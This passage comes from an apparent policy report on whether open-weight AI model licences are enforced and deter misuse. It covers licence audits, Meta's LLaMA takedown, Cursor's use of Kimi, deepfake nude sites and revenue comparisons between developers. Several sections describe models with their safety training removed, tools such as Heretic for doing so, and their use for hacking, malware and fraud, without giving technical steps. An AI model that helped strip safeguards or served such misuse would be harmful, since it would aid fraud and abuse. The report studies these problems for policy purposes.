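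That figure depends heavily on what counts as a violation. When the team applied the rules behind the European Commission's licensing tool to the same links, the figure fell to 3.2%, and under an earlier study's rules it fell to 1.1%. Most of the difference comes from the machine-learning licences. Jewitt and colleagues read these as requiring every program that uses the model to include the original terms, while the European rules were written for ordinary software and omit the special restrictions.

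There is a good case that 35.5% is too high. A licence on a program normally covers only the programmer's own code. If a student writes a small tool that fetches a Cohere model from Cohere's own page, and releases the tool under the MIT licence, she gives nobody new rights in the model. Her users can still read Cohere's terms on the page it comes from. Jewitt and colleagues also found permissive licences on 81.5% of the repositories that use proprietary hosted services, and those licences clearly don't give away the services. But a rule set that ignores AI licences will miss real breaches, so 3.2% is probably too low.

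The audit shows that a program's licence label reveals little about the terms of the model inside it. A company that installs the student's tool and sees "MIT" may well use it commercially. According to the team, choosing a different licence for the program could fix 86% of the conflicts between model and program licences. Conflicts with non-commercial terms are harder to fix, because relicensing the program does not make it lawful to sell a service that depends on the model.

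The second audit looked at permissive licences, which require little more than keeping the licence text and the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to a program, and examined the 28,724 in which all three had permissive labels. Of the 4,077 models in these chains, 95.8% lacked the full licence text and had only a label on the page. Of the programs that used a model with both the text and a notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. By contrast, 74.2% of the programs had complete licence documents for their own code.

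TII's pass-on clause is much more demanding than this because it requires a new agreement at each step. People may be more careful with a licence that visibly restricts them, but the retention rates in the first audit provide no evidence of this.

The same scanning could help a developer find possible breaches, but it doesn't prove them. The first audit found 8,980 links from non-commercial models to permissively licensed programs. Someone would have to open each program and work out whether it earns money, and many will be students' projects.

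### Meta's takedown notice

The best-documented attempt to enforce terms on weights involved Meta's first LLaMA model. In February 2023 Meta offered it to researchers who applied for access, for non-commercial research only. About a week later somebody released the weights as a torrent, which let users copy them directly from one another's computers. A GitHub repository called llama-dl then provided a quick way to download them.

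On 20 March 2023, OpSec Online sent GitHub a takedown notice on Meta's behalf under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). This US law protects websites from liability for their users' infringements if they remove material when a copyright owner complains. No judge reviews the complaint first. In the notice, Meta (2023) asserted that it owned LLaMA and that nobody could distribute it without written permission. The DMCA did not require Meta to explain why copyright would cover a model's weights, and Meta did not do so.

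In the notice, Meta's agent named one repository and said that, judging by a representative number of the copies other users had made of it, all or most of the copies infringed in the same way. GitHub has a special rule for networks of more than 100 linked repositories, and it applied the notice to the whole network of 403. This was efficient for Meta, whose agent did not have to examine hundreds of copies one by one, but hard on anyone whose copy contained nothing objectionable.

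Users can object to a takedown by sending a counter-notice. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the copyright owner has started legal action. A draft counter-notice against Meta's claim circulated online. Its argument was that nobody could own the weights because they came from public data and were functional. Sending such a counter-notice would have forced Meta either to let the repository return or to defend its ownership of the weights in court. No lawsuit seems to have followed, and the question of ownership remained open.

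GitHub could not remove the torrent, and people who had downloaded the weights kept and continued to share them. llama.cpp, a popular program that ran LLaMA on ordinary computers but contained none of its weights, stayed on GitHub. The notice made the leaked model somewhat harder to find for people who would have looked on GitHub first.

Meta has continued to send legal notices, and one led a project called Heretic to withdraw its Llama derivatives, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*.

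The takedown procedure works against copies on a website, such as an EXAONE model posted without its licence. It doesn't help when someone downloads Falcon lawfully and uses it for fraud, because there is no page to take down.

### Cursor and Kimi

In March 2026 users discovered within hours that a commercial model, Composer 2, was built on Moonshot's Kimi technology. Anysphere, the American company that makes the coding assistant Cursor, had launched the model on 19 March. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that the company described it as "frontier-level" and did not mention that anyone else had contributed to it.

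A developer known as Fynn ran Cursor's traffic through a monitoring program on their own computer and found that the requests named the model "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, a form of further training. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* adds that Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of inspection, and that Cursor soon blocked it again. According to BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*, Moonshot employees also found that Composer 2's tokenizer was identical to Kimi's, and publicly asked one of Cursor's founders about the licence and payment.

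Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, confirmed the same day that Composer 2 was built on Kimi. He said that about a quarter of the computing power behind the model had gone into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said that not naming Kimi from the start was "a miss". The company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) now describes the model as an extension of Kimi K2.5.

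It was less clear whether Cursor had broken the licence. Moonshot's licence for the earlier Kimi K2 is the standard MIT text plus a requirement that any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, "prominently display" the model's name in its user interface. BestHub describes the K2.5 terms in much the same way and concludes that Cursor was above the limit because investors valued it at $29.3 billion. A valuation is not revenue, but a company worth that much very likely took in more than $20 million a month. If the public licence applied, Cursor should have shown the name in its interface, not just in a blog post.

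On 20 March Moonshot ended the dispute with a message congratulating Cursor (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Moonshot wrote that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". The message does not specify when the parties made this arrangement, what Cursor paid or whether it was excused from displaying the name. A private contract can completely replace the public terms, so perhaps there was never a breach.

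Outsiders had no way to know that, and if BestHub's account is right, neither did some of Moonshot's own staff. Anyone searching for breaches has the same problem. A fingerprint can show with near certainty that Composer 2 is built on Kimi, but not whether the use is licensed, because that depends on a contract only the parties have read.

The discovery also depended a lot on luck. Cursor had left the model's name in, and it had many technically skilled users, some of whom were curious about a surprisingly good model. If a company had renamed the model, the only evidence would have been tokenizers and fingerprints, which are weaker, and training on Cursor's scale might also blur a fingerprint.

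Being found out had consequences for Cursor that the licence did not impose. In November 2026 the company, by then part of SpaceX, told two US House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk" (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*).

### What the four developers have done

In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that it answered much like one of Mistral's hosted models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an old Mistral model, which the company had trained from Meta's Llama 2. On the model's Hugging Face page, he suggested that the uploader consider crediting Mistral, but he did not publicly demand the model's removal.

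Mistral had never offered those weights to the public, so the leak broke a private arrangement rather than one of its open-weight licences. It is still the clearest evidence of how the company reacts to an unauthorised copy. Mensch had reasons to be relaxed, since the model was out of date, a takedown would not have retrieved the copies, and the attention made Mistral look good. Mistral might have responded differently to a leak of its best current model.

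As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public warning, takedown notice or lawsuit from Cohere, LG or TII over the licence on any of their open weights. Mistral does not appear to have sued anyone over its licences either. Henderson and Lemley found no case in which an AI developer went to court for money or an injunction to enforce terms like these, and that still appears to be true for open weights.

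Companies may still be enforcing the terms. Lawsuits leave a public record, and GitHub publishes the takedown notices it receives, but much of what a company does about a breach stays private. Suppose Cohere learns that a bank has been using one of its non-commercial models to sort customers' complaints. The obvious first step is to email the bank and offer to sell it a licence. If the bank pays, Cohere has gained a customer, and neither side has any reason to announce how it happened. Disputes over LG's licence are even less likely to become public, because the licence sends them to arbitration in Seoul, and arbitration is usually confidential. TII's licence of May 2023 required commercial users to report their revenue every year, so TII could have discovered an underpayment and settled it without anybody else hearing of it.

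Developers also have a reason to send a letter rather than sue. A judge could rule that nobody can own weights, which would weaken the licence on every model they have published.

Private settlements could plausibly explain the lack of public enforcement of commercial terms, but they are a much less likely explanation for the clauses against harm. Cohere has nothing to sell to someone who uses its model for phishing, and that person has no reputation to protect by settling. A developer might quietly ask the person's hosting company, if there is one, to suspend them, but it would normally be glad to announce that it had stopped a fraud. The lack of public cases therefore probably means that the four developers have hardly ever enforced these clauses.

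## Whether licences deter misuse

People sometimes obey a rule that nobody enforces, out of caution or because they think it is fair. A licence's effect on someone's behaviour depends mostly on what that person already has to lose.

### Companies, hobbyists and criminals

A non-commercial licence may deter an established company, which has assets, lawyers and customers. For example, no law apart from copyright stops an insurer from using one of LG's EXAONE models to answer customers' letters, so LG's licence may be the only obstacle. If the insurer ignores the licence, LG could demand money. A large client may also ask about the licence before signing a contract, as may a buyer before taking over the company. A clause against fraud adds much less deterrence, because an insurer that commits fraud already risks prosecution, action by its regulator and damage to its reputation.

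Hobbyists and researchers have less reason to fear a lawsuit, since a developer would gain little by suing a student. A university researcher may still have to satisfy an ethics board or a journal. A hobbyist's main restraint is his own conscience, though he may not want to lose his Hugging Face account. Some follow the terms that take no effort to follow. For example, Ollama, a registry of models for home computers, lists an EXAONE 3.5 model whose safety training someone has removed but whose LG licence text is still attached.

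Someone who plans to defraud pensioners already risks prison. A licence adds a possible civil claim from a developer that is unaware of them. It could matter more where the law has a gap, for example when someone makes sexual deepfakes of adults in a country that has not yet banned them, or asks early questions about a pathogen. The licence may then be the only rule against the misuse, but if no crime is involved, the police have no reason to investigate and the developer has to find the user itself.

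### A calculation with two users

A simple way to think about deterrence is to compare what a user gains by breaking a licence with what he can expect to lose:

expected cost = chance of being caught × penalty + lost business

The table applies this to a software firm and an anonymous fraudster. The numbers are illustrative, but the fraudster's penalty is based on the $100,000 that Briver LLC agreed to pay over websites that made fake nude images (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2025).

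| | Software firm | Anonymous fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance of being caught | 5% | 0.1% |
| Penalty | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Chance × penalty | $20,000 | $100 |
| Lost business | $150,000 | $0 |
| Expected cost | $170,000 | $100 |

A firm wants to build a product on a Cohere model that is free only for non-commercial use. Adapting the best permissively licensed model would cost $60,000 more, so the firm would save that much by breaking the licence. The firm also hopes to win a contract worth $300,000 in profit, and there is a 50% chance that the client will ask about the licence and reject the deal. The expected loss of profit is therefore $150,000.

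In this example, the firm keeps to the licence because it could lose business. Without that risk, the expected cost of breaking the licence would be $20,000, and breaking it would be profitable. To deter the firm by the penalty alone, Cohere would have to raise the chance of catching it from 5% to more than 15%. The risk of losing a cautious client therefore deters the firm more than the threat of legal action does, and a firm whose clients never ask about licensing may well break the licence.

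For the fraudster, the chance of being caught matters most. A penalty ten times as large would raise his expected cost only from $100 to $1,000, and by less if he owns nothing but a laptop and couldn't pay. The developer would have to catch one such person in five, instead of one in a thousand, before the expected penalty matched his gain. Criminal law is a stronger deterrent. If he has a 1% chance of a prison sentence that he would pay $500,000 to avoid, the expected cost is $5,000. A fraudster who accepts that risk is unlikely to be deterred by the $100 that the licence adds.

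The firm's $60,000 is what it gains by using one model instead of another, while the fraudster's $20,000 is everything he steals. If a model under Apache 2.0 writes equally convincing emails, he can switch to it, avoid even the $100, and steal just as much. A licence can therefore change which model a criminal uses without preventing the crime.

### What companies do

Lawyers tell companies to take these licences seriously. Cooley calls licensing "the threshold issue" and advises clients to confirm, before they deploy a model, that its licence permits their planned use. It also tells them to trace the history of weights that someone else has modified and to plan for changes in the terms. Some clients will ignore this advice.

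A few companies have sought permission. FriendliAI seems to have obtained a commercial licence to host EXAONE, and Moonshot described Cursor's use of Kimi as part of a commercial partnership. Companies that avoid a restricted model altogether are harder to document. A bank that rejects a Cohere model because of its licence, for example, uses another model and has no reason to announce it. One person on Hugging Face advised others to stay away from Mistral's restricted models, which is weak evidence that some people avoid them.

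Other businesses ignore the terms. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, identified 188 web applications in seven directories of AI tools. Of these, 52 ran on "uncensored" models, which lack effective safeguards, and offered services such as erotic role-play, hacking help and malicious code. At least 25.5% of the open models behind these services were used in breach of their licences. One service reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. If half of the users paid, it took in about $140,000 a month, and a penalty like Briver's would be less than a month's income.

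These businesses are not typical, so the figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary firms break licences, but it suggests that revenue alone doesn't make a company careful. The software firm in the example obeyed the licence because its client asked questions, and people who pay for uncensored chat probably don't ask about licences.

The services behind the other three-quarters of the models were not necessarily obeying a restriction either, because some models' licences don't restrict use. For example, Venice.ai, a company that sells access to many AI models, commissioned a version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests, according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a census of altered models. A Llama model, which comes with a list of forbidden uses, would have been a riskier choice for such a product, although there is no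 evidence that Venice chose Mistral for its licence.

### Fake nude images

According to McDuff and colleagues, the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion first released it with clauses restricting its use, later switched to an open-source licence and then restored the restrictions. Typical bans on harassment and on exploiting minors would plainly cover a fake nude picture of a real schoolgirl. Yet a San Francisco official said that people had used Stable Diffusion to create several of the websites that produce such pictures (SFist, 2024). Newer versions had safeguards against this, but the older ones were still available.

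In August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the owners of 16 of these websites. Users could upload a photograph of a clothed woman or girl and pay for a realistic nude version. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first six months of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024). Chiu's deputy said the pictures have no marks that link them to a particular website, so neither a victim who finds one online nor the model's developer could easily tell who made it.

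The city relied on state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child pornography, and on California's Unfair Competition Law. Its announcement lists no claim about a model's licence. The city was not a party to any such licence, and it did not need to prove who owned the weights.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, expected difficulties because many of the defendants were abroad. But she told Fortune (2024) that the city could win by default if they ignored the case, and then obtain orders affecting the companies that register web addresses, host sites and process payments. Some of the companies and organisations that manage web addresses cooperated without a final judgment. By June 2025 ten of the most-visited sites had gone offline or become inaccessible in California. Briver had accepted its $100,000 penalty and a permanent ban on running such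 websites.

The case was still open in February 2026. Chiu said in an interview that two defendants had settled and that he expected default judgments against at least three more (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). His office was still trying to serve papers on another defendant. Eleven of the original sites had shut down, at least in California.

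Briver's $100,000 penalty was small for the size of the trade. If the 16 sites had equal traffic, Briver's two would have had 25 million visits in six months, making the penalty 0.4 cents a visit. Losing the websites probably cost the company more.

Other authorities have used similar methods. The US Justice Department seized websites that published fake nude images (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). In September 2026, New York prosecutors seized 12 more sites, whose pictures used the likenesses of 1,200 people (Cole, *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, 2026). San Francisco has demanded that Apple and Google act on 13 apps in their stores (Tate, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*, 2026).

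Some people may have read Stable Diffusion's terms and decided not to build such a website, but they would have left no trace. The ban did not stop the trade from growing very large. Public law has since closed some of the sites, but it was applied to businesses that need a web address and a way to take payments, and a man who makes such pictures on his own computer needs neither.

### Llama and the Chinese military

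Military researchers in China seem to have had even less reason to worry about a licence. In a June 2024 paper, six researchers described adapting an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model, which they called ChatBIT, to gather and process military intelligence. Pomfret and Pang (2024) report in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that two of the researchers' three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. Two researchers at a state aviation company described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare.

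Meta's terms prohibited military uses, warfare and espionage. Molly Montgomery, a Meta director, said any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Pomfret and Pang noted that Meta had few ways to enforce that policy because its models were public. Meta could hardly have recovered the weights from a Chinese military institute, and suing the institute would probably have achieved nothing.

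The researchers named Llama in a published paper, and would have left the name out if they had feared the licence. The ban was more useful to Meta, which could tell journalists and American politicians that it had not approved of the use.

ChatBIT may not have been very dangerous. Its makers used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Meta's Joelle Pineau called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the data behind most such models, and Reuters could not confirm what it could do. The Chinese army could also have built on a Chinese model. A stricter licence on Llama might therefore have made little difference to the army's capabilities, even if the researchers had obeyed it.

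### Models without safety training

Many people publish models whose safety training they have removed, so researchers can count these models, which they can't do with private conversations. Removing safety training is not in itself misuse. A novelist might do it because the original model refuses to write about a murder.

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). For the period from January 2024 to early March 2026, 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models without safeguards and another 8,164 repackaged copies that are easier to run at home.

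The altered models comply with unsafe requests far more often than unaltered ones. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 80.0% on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. The 20 included one derivative of TII's Falcon and three derivatives of Mistral's models, one of which was the most compliant of all. None were derived from Cohere's or LG's models.

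10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on GitHub that used or recommended such models, and classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious. These were for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that exploits the lack of safeguards. The others could serve good or bad purposes. Reports of actual crimes are mostly anecdotal. WYSU mentions a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives, and a cybercrime forum user who wanted help with scam calls. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced members taught new ones to build cheap alternatives to commercial criminal tools.

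Some misuse of open models does not breach their licences. One person built two hacking tools on an altered version of Mixtral. Using them may well be a crime, but Mixtral's Apache 2.0 licence does not prohibit it.

The figures from 10a Labs allow a rough comparison between model families with and without behavioural-use clauses. McDuff and colleagues list Llama and Google's Gemma as having such clauses and Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen as having none, although individual releases vary. About 57% of the altered models and copies came from Western families and 38% from Chinese ones. Among the Western models whose origin 10a Labs could identify, Llama made up 52%, Gemma 17% and Mistral 15%. Qwen made up 80% of the Chinese models.

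Llama and Gemma: 57% × (52% + 17%) ≈ 39%

Mistral and Qwen: 57% × 15% + 38% × 80% ≈ 39%

Llama and Gemma are as common among the altered models as the other pair, so the clauses didn't keep people away from Llama, though they may still have had some effect. If Llama and Gemma had twice as many users as the other pair, for example, people would have altered them at half the rate. 10a Labs thinks people alter Qwen mainly because it is widely available, not because they prefer Chinese models.

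The same explanation probably applies to the developers outside the West and China. Models from countries such as the United Arab Emirates and South Korea account for only about 1% of the total. It would be wrong to credit TII's or LG's licence for that without knowing how many people use Falcon and EXAONE.

### How to test whether a licence works

None of these studies compares the same model with and without a restriction. They count misuse that happened, so they leave out anyone who read the terms and gave up. They also miss private use and altered models that nobody labelled. 10a Labs used an AI model to sort its search results and did not check the model's accuracy against human judgements. Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 uncensored models, but not all of these had safeguards removed. The count includes base models that never had safety training, such as Mistral 7B, which alone had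 over 19 million downloads.

A developer could test this more fairly by assigning licences to its models at random. If Mistral had 40 small, low-risk models, each specialised in a different language or subject, it could release 20 under Apache 2.0 and 20 under the same text with a list of forbidden uses. Half the models in each group should require users to click to accept the terms, since the click might have an effect of its own. Mistral would publish the models identically in every other way. After a year, researchers who did not know the models' licences would count each model's derivatives without safety training, the malicious programs built on it and the companies that openly used it.

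The test would have to be large. Suppose 5% of derivatives in the Apache group lacked safety training, and 4% in the restricted group. Researchers would need nearly 7,000 derivatives in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. In practice they would need more, because a few people alter many models at once, so the derivatives are not independent.

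Misuse could also move from the restricted group to the other. If each group would have had 100 malicious programs, and the licence led the makers of 30 in the restricted group to switch, researchers would count 70 in that group and 130 in the other. The licence would appear to have nearly halved misuse, but the total would still be 200. To detect this, Mistral could release another set of models, all with the restriction, and see whether misuse fell overall or people switched to other developers' models.

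A cheaper study could examine a licence change on weights that are already public. Researchers would measure misuse before and after the change and compare it with misuse of a similar model whose terms stayed the same. Sokhansanj's data would help because his program records each model's licence and creation date and can run repeatedly. But old copies keep circulating under the old terms, and people lose interest in ageing models whatever the licence, so a small effect would be hard to detect.

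### The case for restrictions

Licences may influence what people regard as acceptable, so supporters don't have to show that they stop determined criminals. McDuff and colleagues found that many developers had adopted similar clauses, and see a consensus forming about which ones are needed. They add that PEReN, a French government centre that advises on digital regulation, prefers very open models whose licences still rule out unethical use. An engineer whose manager asks for a program that writes fake customer reviews could point to such a clause and refuse.

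Licences could plausibly deter misuse by setting a norm, but some users reject that norm. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the Heretic tool for removing safety training from models, told NPR that a small group of AI companies decides what is acceptable and that this creates a stifling climate. Adding more forbidden uses to a licence is unlikely to persuade him.

Licences may also give hosts a reason to remove models. According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face prohibits uncensored models in its content policy but acts only when users report them. A developer whose licence forbids the use can make a stronger complaint than one that chose Apache 2.0. Meta's legal notice led the Heretic project to withdraw its Llama derivatives.

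Acting against a few accounts could have a large effect. Three accounts published 52% of the repackaged copies in 10a Labs' census, and Sokhansanj found that 20 accounts were responsible for 85.8% of recorded downloads. Deleting the original models would achieve much less. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 repackaged copies for each original, and Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had spread to other platforms. Weidmann is already preparing to keep his tool available if websites remove altered models. Hosts can enforce their own rules regardless of the licence, so the licence mainly helps a developer get a reluctant host to act.

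The argument that licences deter misuse is strongest for large firms. A phone maker that installed an altered model on every handset would spread it far more widely than any hobbyist could, but its lawyers would read the licence first. Mainstream services seem to avoid altered models. Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives programs access to models from many hosts. Licences probably explain only part of this, since hosts also have reputations to protect and may see too little demand.

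Supporters can also argue that the alternatives are weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* described technical methods for reducing the risks of open-weight models as immature. A licence takes a developer very little effort to write, so even a small benefit might justify it if the burden on other people is also small.

### What honest users lose

Honest people bear most of that burden, because they are the ones who obey the licence. They also have good reasons to use models that don't refuse. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told NPR that such models help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, said that police could use them to simulate possible attacks. A cautious police lawyer might reject a model whose licence bans "harmful information" without exception, but the ban would not stop a terrorist from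 using it.

Licence terms could also obstruct safety research. Sokhansanj's test included a request for a phishing script aimed at elderly people, and neither Cohere's policy nor LG's licence has an exception for such tests. He chose his models for other reasons, so the absence of Cohere and LG from his sample is not evidence that their terms deterred him. But a university that reads those terms strictly could stop a similar study, and the public would then know less about how safe the models are.

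McDuff and colleagues, who support these clauses, accept that restrictive licences could slow research and confuse people about what they may do. They also describe how the original use restrictions on Dolma, a large collection of training text, hindered further releases. Changing to a more permissive licence enabled Dolma's makers to release their OLMo models, which they had trained on it, under Apache 2.0.

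Developers could reduce the burden on researchers by adding an exception for safety testing. This would weaken deterrence very little, because a fraudster who might claim that his phishing emails were a test would have ignored the ban anyway. But a company could try to claim the exception for other uses, such as "testing" invented reviews on real customers. The exception should therefore let researchers generate harmful material to study a model, but not use that material on people who haven't agreed to take part.

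## Whether the restrictions last: how the four developers changed their terms

A restriction on one model loses much of its effect once the same developer publishes a better model on looser terms. Since 2023 TII, Cohere, LG and Mistral have all dropped important limits on commercial use. TII gave up its royalty within a month, while Cohere kept its non-commercial terms for about two years. Mistral loosened its terms and then tightened them again.

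| Date | Release | Commercial terms |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | TII, Falcon 40B | Royalty on successful commercial use |
| 31 May 2023 | TII, Falcon 40B (same weights) | Apache 2.0 |
| September 2023 | TII, Falcon 180B | Free, but hosts need a separate licence |
| 2024 | Cohere, Command R | Non-commercial |
| May 2024 | TII, Falcon 2 | Free, including hosting |
| 29 May 2024 | Mistral, Codestral | Non-Production License |
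| July 2024 | Mistral, Large 2 | Research License |
| 30 January 2025 | Mistral, Small 3 | Apache 2.0 |
| 2025 | LG, EXAONE 4.0 | Research and education; earlier models allowed only research |
| 2 December 2025 | Mistral, Large 3 and Ministral 3 | Apache 2.0 |
| 9 December 2025 | Mistral, Devstral 2 | Free below a revenue threshold |
| 16 March 2026 | Mistral, Small 4 | Apache 2.0 |
| 28 April 2026 | Mistral, Medium 3.5 | Free except for companies with large revenue |
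| 20 May 2026 | Cohere, Command A+ | Apache 2.0 |
| 31 July 2026 | LG, K-EXAONE 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| 29 October 2026 | Mistral, Large 4 | Free, but hosts need a separate licence |

### How the terms changed

When TII released Falcon 40B in May 2023, its licence required commercially successful users to pay a royalty. On 31 May, TII moved the model to Apache 2.0, which removed the royalty even for people who had already downloaded the weights. TII then restricted hosting of Falcon 180B in September, but dropped that limit with Falcon 2 eight months later. Its general licence of December 2024 has no commercial limit either.

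When Cohere released Command R in 2024, users on Hugging Face asked for a more permissive licence. In the discussion with mrfakename, Cohere replied that it wanted people to "experiment, explore and build", but only for non-commercial purposes. It had started from a Creative Commons licence because people already knew those licences. Two years later it released Command A+ under Apache 2.0, a first for the Command models, which are its main products. Aidan Gomez, its chief executive, called this a first for the company, according to VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations*, but Cohere had said in its 2024 reply that its Aya model was already under Apache 2.0.

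With EXAONE 4.0, LG added education to the permitted uses and gave up its claim to own the model's outputs. A year later, it removed every commercial limit from K-EXAONE 2.0. The earlier EXAONE models kept their own licences.

Mistral has changed direction most often. It put Mistral Large 2 under the Research License one day after Meta released the larger Llama 3.1, and Willison, in *Mistral Large 2*, judged Mistral's terms less open than Meta's. Six months later, in *Mistral Small 3*, Mistral AI (2025) renewed its commitment to Apache 2.0 for general-purpose models and promised to "progressively move away" from the Research License. It did this through new releases, and in October 2025 its documentation still listed Codestral, Mistral Large, Pixtral Large and Ministral 8B under their old restrictive licences.

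Mistral AI kept its promise on general-purpose models for 15 months. In March 2026 it presented Mistral Small 4's Apache licence as "continuing our commitment" to open AI (*Introducing Mistral Small 4*, 2026). Six weeks later it released Medium 3.5, a larger general-purpose model, under a licence with an exception for companies with large revenue.

Mistral replaced Medium 3.5 with Large 4 and wrote another licence for the new model, the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License. Cornelißen explains that a company that sells "Model as a Service", or has an affiliate that does, needs Mistral's permission for any commercial use. The term covers giving customers access through an API or hosted endpoint with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. Software that uses the model for fixed functions and services that only forward requests to someone else's host don't count. Cornelißen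 notes that the licence doesn't define meaningful control, so it is unclear whether a product with a free-text chat box counts.

A bank that earns $25 million a month may not use Devstral 2 under the free licence, but it may run Large 4. A small hosting company may use Devstral 2 under that licence but may not run Large 4. Mistral's terms are therefore now close to those TII chose for Falcon 180B three years earlier. Large 4's terms are looser than those of Medium 3.5 for large companies that don't sell hosting, but tighter for hosts than the Apache licence on Large 3.

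### The developers' own reasons

Mistral gave a commercial reason for restricting its weights in 2024. When the developers loosened their terms, they mostly spoke of openness and control.

In *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023), TII attributed the end of the royalty to "global demand for inclusive access to AI" and expected the change to strengthen the United Arab Emirates' position as a leader in AI. LG AI Research said it changed its terms "to further promote openness and adoption". Cohere (2026) stressed sovereignty, meaning an organisation's control over its own data and AI systems, and its co-founder Nick Frosst argued that organisations should own their "intelligence layer instead of renting it". Mistral's Arthur Mensch said that open source keeps advanced AI from ending up with "a few actors" (quoted in Dotson, *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*, 2026).

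None of this explains the timing, though the developers may well believe it. A hospital had as much reason to want control of its data in 2024, when Cohere would have required it to buy a licence, as in 2026. Explanations for the timing have to rely mostly on inference.

### Competition from permissive models

A developer that restricts its weights competes with many that don't. In a study published in August 2026, Chae and colleagues also sorted their January sample of 500 popular models by licence. The last row of the table is what remains after subtracting the other groups.

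| Terms | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence | 307 | 61.4% |
| Custom licence with an acceptable use policy | 89 | 17.8% |
| Google's Gemma terms, with a separate use policy | 17 | 3.4% |
| No explicit licence | 75 | 15.0% |
| Other, including "modified MIT" | about 12 | 2.4% |

The permissive group is slightly too large because it includes eight models under Creative Commons licences, some of which may bar commercial use, and one under the Falcon 2 licence, which forbids harmful uses. Without these nine, the permissive share would still be 59.6%. The study counted models at only one point in time, so it can't show whether restrictive terms are becoming rarer, and it predates the Apache releases by Cohere and LG. But at least a fifth of the most popular models still had restrictive terms, largely because of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

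Nearly a third of the permissive models were from Alibaba's Qwen family, which fits the theory that Chinese competition pushed the other developers to loosen their terms. A company is unlikely to pay for a restricted model if a better one is free. VentureBeat reported that Command A+ trailed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax on demanding coding tasks and general intelligence. LG compared K-EXAONE 2.0 mainly with Chinese models. Mistral Large 4 scores 26 points on the research firm Artificial Analysis's general index, against 32 for the Chinese models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. Microsoft, which sells access to Mistral Large 3, advertised it as the strongest fully open model "developed outside of China".

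The timing also fits in one case. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence ten days before Mistral promised to move away from the Research License, and Mistral praised R1 in its post. But Mistral called R1 "complementary" and did not link the model to its change of licence, which it could have planned earlier.

Other cases fit this theory less well. When TII dropped its royalty in 2023, it named Meta's LLaMA and Stability AI's StableLM as the rivals that Falcon had beaten. LLaMA was then available only for non-commercial research, so an Apache licence gave Falcon an advantage unrelated to Chinese competition. Mistral also tightened its terms in December 2025 and April 2026, when Chinese competition was strong. Some Chinese models have restrictions too. According to Cornelißen, Moonshot requires companies with more than $20 million in group revenue to sign a separate agreement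 for its Kimi K3 model. Competition probably makes it hard to charge ordinary users for a second-best model, but developers can still restrict large companies or hosts.

### Lawyers and governments

Customers' legal departments may have pushed developers towards standard licences, since a lawyer who has already approved Apache 2.0 for other software has little new to review. TII and Cohere come close to giving this reason. TII listed "easier license management" among the benefits of a royalty-free Falcon, and Cohere advertised Command A+ as having "no licensing restrictions". Both evidently expected customers to care about licence terms, but neither named a customer that had rejected a model because of them.

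Governments may also influence licence terms. LG built both K-EXAONE models under the South Korean science ministry's Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project but used Apache 2.0 only for the second, so taking part in the project did not by itself require that licence. The ministry may have changed its conditions, or LG may have hoped to impress the officials who were about to assess the second model. LG's announcement mentions the assessment but does not connect it with the licence.

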